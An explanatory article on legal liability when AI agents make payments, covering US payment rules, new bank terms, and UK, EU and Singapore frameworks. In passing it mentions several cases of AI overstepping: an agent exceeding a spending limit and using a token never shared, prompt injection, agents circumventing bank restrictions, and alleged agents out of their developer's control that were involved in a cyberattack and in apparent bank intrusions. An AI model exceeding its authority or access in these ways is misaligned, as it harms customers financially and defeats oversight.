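Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend no more than $700 on a hotel, and the agent books a non-refundable room for $1,400. A log can show that the agent exceeded the limit, but not who has to cover the extra $700. In the US, that depends mostly on how the agent paid and on whether the customer is a consumer or a business.

The legal briefing on Mondaq describes the law between customers and banks as largely settled. A customer who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, generally bears the loss unless the customer had already told the bank that the third party's permission was over, or the bank broke its own security procedures. The law gives much less guidance on disputes between the customer and the company that provides the agent.

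### One overpayment under three US laws

Regulation E, a federal rule, covers most electronic payments an agent makes from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments but not most wire transfers. Under the rule, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer, and it has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorised.

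The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank password counts as an access device. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a relative or colleague access is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority, which is very close to the hotel case. The customer can't overturn this result by proving the $700 limit, so the text is harsher than Mondaq's description of such transfers as presumed authorised.

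Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", which it defines as an individual or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer with a tool, or that the consumer furnished the password to the agent's provider, and the consumer would lose on either argument. The result should be different if the agent found a password the consumer had never shared, as the PocketOS agent found its token. The transfer would then resemble one by a thief, and a consumer who reported it promptly would normally lose no more than $50.

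A transfer caused by prompt injection is harder to classify, because Regulation E doesn't settle whether the customer who gave the agent access or the fraudster who manipulated it made the transfer. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

For credit cards, Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card lacks actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable to believe that someone may act for them. Mondaq says this standard "arguably" covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The official commentary supports that reading, since it makes a cardholder who lets someone use the card liable if that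 person spends more than allowed, until the cardholder notifies the issuer.

A cardholder may also be able to dispute the charge under Regulation Z, which covers goods or services that the consumer didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This would help if the hotel had no room on the night, but probably not if it provided what the agent booked. The rule also refers to acceptance by the consumer's "designee", so the hotel could argue that the agent accepted the room on the cardholder's behalf.

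According to Mondaq, some customers who merely dislike an agent's choice will likely present their complaint as a failure of acceptance or delivery. If the customer wins, the merchant usually bears the loss. Merchants with too many disputes also risk penalties or losing their card processing. Large merchants can use contracts to pass these losses to the agent's provider, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

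If a company's agent pays by bank transfer, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies. All 50 states have adopted it in nearly the same form. The bank and the company can agree on a security procedure, such as requiring a valid token with each payment. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. The company can avoid this by proving that the payment came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through a source it controlled, but it could hardly prove that if its own agent made the payment.

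Article 4A also requires the bank to follow the company's written instructions about which payments to accept, provided they don't conflict with the agreement between them and the bank has reasonable time to act. For example, the company could instruct the bank to refuse any payment above $700 made with the agent's credential. If the bank then accepted a payment of $1,400, it couldn't use the security procedure to make the company pay. The company doesn't get this protection from a limit set only in the agent's prompt or at the company's own gateway.

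The company would probably also bear the loss of the $8,400 sent to the false supplier's account. The agent had authority to pay invoices, and the bank followed the procedure. Under Article 4A, the bank that receives a transfer may rely on the account number even if the name and number identify different people, as long as it doesn't know about the mismatch.

| How the agent pays | US law | Who normally bears the loss | What could change the result |
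|---|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Regulation E | The consumer, if they shared access | The consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers |
| With a consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The consumer, if the agent had apparent authority | The consumer had notified the issuer, or the merchant didn't deliver as agreed |
| By a company's bank transfer | Article 4A | The company, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure | The bank ignored a written limit |

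In each case, the customer might still recover the money from the agent's provider. According to Mondaq, general principles of common law apply to these disputes, and the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The customer's case would be fairly easy if a $700 limit was on record, and much harder if the customer had asked only for a "suitable" room. The provider's terms might limit what either customer could recover.

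### What the new bank terms add

A bank can't use its terms to remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits such waivers. The terms therefore matter most where the law already puts the loss on the customer or leaves open who bears it.

Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat a request from a third-party agent as if it came directly from the customer, according to the bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new section as deeming an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do, according to National Law Review.

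Much of this extends an older rule to software. The previous version, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already made customers responsible for people they had delegated access to. This included transactions the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited holding the customer responsible.

The requirement that customers prove they withdrew an agent's permission is new. The Swedish business newspaper Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must withdraw permission in time, keep evidence of this and show it to the bank on request. They remain liable until the bank has received notice. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always tell when it happens.

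That is a fair reason to require notice from a customer who has only pressed "disconnect" in the agent's app. But under Regulation E, a customer has to notify the bank and doesn't have to prove that they also notified the agent. If Wells Fargo received notice but refused to refund later transfers because the customer lacked that proof, the customer would have a strong argument that the term was unenforceable. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on. For transfers covered by Regulation E, the answer should depend on whether the customer had also told the bank.

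JPMorgan Chase's new Digital Services Agreement bars third parties from using customers' login details. According to National Law Review, a customer who gives an agent access anyway authorises everything it does. In *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, More quotes the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon: "There's a liability transfer." More and Realtid report that the agreement took effect on 27 October 2026, but National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027.

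The March version, JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), already presumed that the bank's records of a customer's instructions were accurate, and made those records binding unless they contained an obvious error. That exception wouldn't have helped the hotel customer, because the bank's records would correctly show an instruction to pay $1,400.

Citigroup holds customers responsible even if an outside AI tool is hacked or leaks their login details. These terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Of the new terms, the one covering leaks and hacks looks the least likely to hold up against a consumer. A customer hasn't furnished a password to a thief who steals it from an AI company, and under the commentary to Regulation E, a bank can't increase a consumer's liability because the consumer was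 careless.

PNC and Citizens have adopted similar positions, as has at least one retailer. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that Target now classifies purchases by agents as authorised by the customer.

### Whether these terms discourage safe access

Critics can argue that a bank that doesn't pay for agents' mistakes has little reason to prevent them. Disputes over cash machines offer a precedent. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains that US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while customers in Britain had to prove that the bank was wrong. Anderson argued that British banks became careless as a result, and that US banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries' banking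 systems also differed in other ways.

Under Citi's terms, customers take on extra liability if they use an outside agent but not if they use Citi's own, so the terms may steer customers towards the bank's products as well as away from risk. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, told Wired that banks are blocking outside agents while building their own.

However, the terms probably change banks' incentives less than they appear to. Regulation E already put the loss on consumers who shared their passwords, so banks had little direct liability to avoid. Banks still bear losses when thieves steal passwords, so they have a reason to discourage sharing. National Law Review also notes that an official route for agents would help a bank argue that customers who shared their passwords had acted unreasonably. A bank could therefore want both strict terms and a safe route for agents.

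Banks have built safer access when it benefited them. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* describe a service that lets customers authorize the bank to share their data with a named company, and explain how to stop the sharing. JPMorgan Chase charges the data company Plaid a fraction of a cent each time it retrieves customer data, according to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*. The bank received 1.89 billion such requests from intermediaries in one month, so even tiny fees could make this access worth maintaining.

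American Express has an authorised connection with Meta's Muse assistant that lets users grant, limit and revoke access, according to the investor David Sacks, quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). The company also plans to protect cardholders from agents' errors. It earns money when customers spend, whereas a bank loses cheap deposits when an agent moves savings to a better account. This one example suggests, but can't prove, that the effect on a firm's business matters more than liability for errors.

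Regulators could improve the incentive by dividing the loss between customers and banks. Customers would bear losses from sharing a password only if their bank had offered a way to grant limited access instead. The bank would bear the loss if it let through a payment that exceeded those limits. Article 4A already gives companies similar protection through written instructions, and consumers need it more because they can rarely negotiate their terms.

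### The unsettled US open-banking rule

A regulator could also require banks to provide access. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requiring banks to share account data, free of charge through software interfaces, with consumers and the third parties they authorise. Bank trade groups sued the same day. A federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

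The CFPB sent a rewritten open-banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the agency is moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. Experts cited in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) say either banks or financial technology companies will probably sue, depending on how the rule treats fees. The CFPB also has to settle in the rewrite who counts as a consumer's authorised representative, which could determine whether an agent's provider qualifies for access.

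Even a final rule might do little for an agent that pays bills. The 2024 rule covered access to data and didn't require banks to carry out payment orders from third parties, so a bank could comply with a similar rule and still limit outside agents to reading balances.

### The UK, the EU and Singapore

Solicitors Journal says that the UK has no specific guidance on liability when an agent helps start a payment. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority published in July 2026, found that the payment rules assume a person approves each transaction and don't yet fit an agent that pays under a standing instruction. GoCardless, a payments company that is building services for this market, reports in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) that the review nevertheless found the existing framework sound.

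The review describes five levels of AI autonomy. At the "approver" level, the AI prepares an action and the customer approves it. At the "observer" level, the AI acts within agreed limits and the customer monitors the results. The current rules fit the approver level much better than the observer level.

On 14 July 2026, the UK Treasury said that a forthcoming consultation would develop a "trust framework" for agent payments. It is meant to cover legal liability, checks on agents' identities and standards for authentication between machines. This commitment to consult creates no duties yet.

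An existing UK rule could matter sooner. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, small charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, normally up to £85,000. The rule covers fraud that deceives the customer. If a false invoice deceives only the agent, the payment firm could argue that it doesn't have to reimburse the customer.

EU law may give agent providers a right of access to customers' bank accounts that US law doesn't. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must accept payment orders from a licensed payment initiation provider acting with the customer's consent, even if the two companies have no contract. The bank may refuse a provider only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator. An AI company could rely on this right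 only if it held the required licence, which excludes an unlicensed company that logs in with a customer's password.

The directive also treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. A record showing that someone used valid credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and it can't use its terms to reduce a consumer's rights. Customers can still lose the refund through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that sharing a password qualifies. The proposed Payment Services Regulation would replace these rules but isn't yet law.

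The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. They must test their systems, report major incidents and include specified terms in contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical functions, these terms include the right to inspect and audit the supplier. DORA therefore helps a bank control an agent it buys, but doesn't give the bank the same rights over an agent a customer brings, because that agent's provider isn't the bank's supplier.

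The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to a list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not making payments. An agent that decides who gets a loan could therefore be subject to these duties, but the accounts-payable agent and the hotel agent normally wouldn't be.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends limiting what agents can access, choosing when a person must approve an action, and making people accountable for the results. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines for financial firms on AI risks in November 2025.

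| Place | Binding law | Proposal | Voluntary guidance or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Regulation E; Regulation Z; state versions of Article 4A | Rewritten open-banking rule | NIST's identity tenets |
| UK | Payment Services Regulations 2017; fraud reimbursement rule | Trust framework for agent payments | Mills Review |
| EU | Second Payment Services Directive; DORA; AI Act, whose high-risk list omits payments | Payment Services Regulation | None specific to agent payments among the measures above |
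| Singapore | General payment and contract law | Financial regulator's guidelines on AI risks, as proposed in 2025 | Model framework for agents |

### Six ways to enforce a rule

| Method | Who acts | Main evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of access | The bank or other API provider | Its own records of logins and calls | It blocks the agent or cancels its credential |
| Contract | Any party to the agreement | The terms, the mandate and the logs | Loss of the account, or liability for the damage |
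| Network penalties | The card network, usually through its member banks | Registration records, transaction details and dispute rates | Fines, or removal from the network |
| Supervision | Financial regulators | Inspections and the firm's internal documents | Orders to fix problems, fines, or limits on business |
| Civil suits | Customers, companies and public authorities | Documents and testimony that make the claim more likely than not | Damages, refunds and court orders |
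| Criminal law | Prosecutors | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a person's state of mind | Fines, and prison for individuals |

Refusing access is the fastest of these and the only one that can reliably stop a payment before it happens. JPMorgan Chase extended its refusals to card payments in November and began blocking agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Refusal is effective because the bank can act on suspicion without proving anything to a court, but this also lets a bank block a competitor on security grounds.

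A company that ignores a refusal can face legal consequences. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* treat using AI agents designed to circumvent its restrictions as unauthorised entry. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company that accessed Facebook accounts with the users' permission broke federal computer crime law by continuing after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. The court also held that merely breaking a website's terms isn't enough. A bank that wants to rely on this decision should therefore send the agent's provider a direct written demand to stop.

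Contracts can govern conduct that no regulator covers, but they bind only the parties, and the stronger party usually writes them. Wells Fargo's May agreement required customers to arbitrate most disputes and give up the right to join class actions. A customer who lost $700 would have little reason to pursue a long case alone. Regulation E helps a little by letting consumers who prove a violation recover legal costs and a modest sum on top of the actual loss.

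The card networks can act against many companies at once through their registration and record-keeping requirements. They have no such power over payments made without a card, so an agent provider that loses access to the card networks could still pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

Supervisors can examine a bank's controls before anyone loses money, but their power depends partly on how precise the rules are. Knight Capital paid a penalty under a rule that required automatic limits on orders, and no comparable US rule requires such limits on agents' payments. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that two federal banking agencies have adopted a new definition of "unsafe or unsound practice" that focuses on material financial risks. Under that definition, supervisors may find it harder to act on a flaw in a bank's agent controls if it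 hasn't yet threatened serious losses.

*Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the banking agencies have separately proposed revising their guidance on the risks of outside suppliers. Such guidance covers companies that a bank chooses to work with, so, like DORA, it probably does not cover a customer's own agent.

Public authorities can sue companies that banking supervisors don't oversee. The Federal Trade Commission recently settled with two payment processors that it accused of helping dishonest merchants. One agreed to pay $4.85 million and monitor merchants more closely, and the other agreed to provide $12 million in redress. Neither case involved AI agents, but both show that a US regulator can pursue an intermediary for failing to deal with fraud by others. The regulator might try the same approach with an agent provider that ignored repeated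 complaints.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed models capable of cyberattacks without adequate safeguards. Infobae reports that the complaint concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and estimates that about 700 agents took some 17,600 actions. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but disclosed only 27 incidents. California has yet to prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

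The lawsuit shows that discovery and official investigations can provide additional evidence. In a payment dispute, a customer who can't obtain the agent provider's records may be unable to show whether the provider, a fraudster or the customer's own vague instruction caused the loss.

### Arizona's criminal investigation

On 18 November 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies. She said it concerned the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Her office is examining whether there are ongoing violations of Arizona law.

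Mayes announced no charges and didn't name the other companies. She said her office had contacted banks in Arizona but declined to identify them or describe their responses. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. According to Infobae, nothing made public so far explains what the agents did inside the banks or identifies any affected customers.

Nobody has publicly connected earlier reports to the investigation. In October, Axios reported that banks had found traces of agents in customers' accounts. The Blaze, citing a later CBS News interview with an Axios reporter, says that many of the agents seemed to have valid login details, while other activity suggested access without permission. Sacks argued that most of the activity Axios described involved customers sharing their passwords, which he said was not a cyberattack. Arizona sued OpenAI on 14 October, but that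 civil case concerns ChatGPT's design and its effects on minors.

In a prosecution, it would matter a great deal whether customers had shared access to their accounts or agents had stolen it. If customers gave agents their passwords, the banks might claim a breach of their terms, but prosecutors would have to explain why access with the customer's consent was a crime. If agents entered accounts without anyone's permission, prosecutors could more easily treat the access itself as unlawful. They would then probably have to show what people at the AI company knew or intended, because an agent can't be a defendant.
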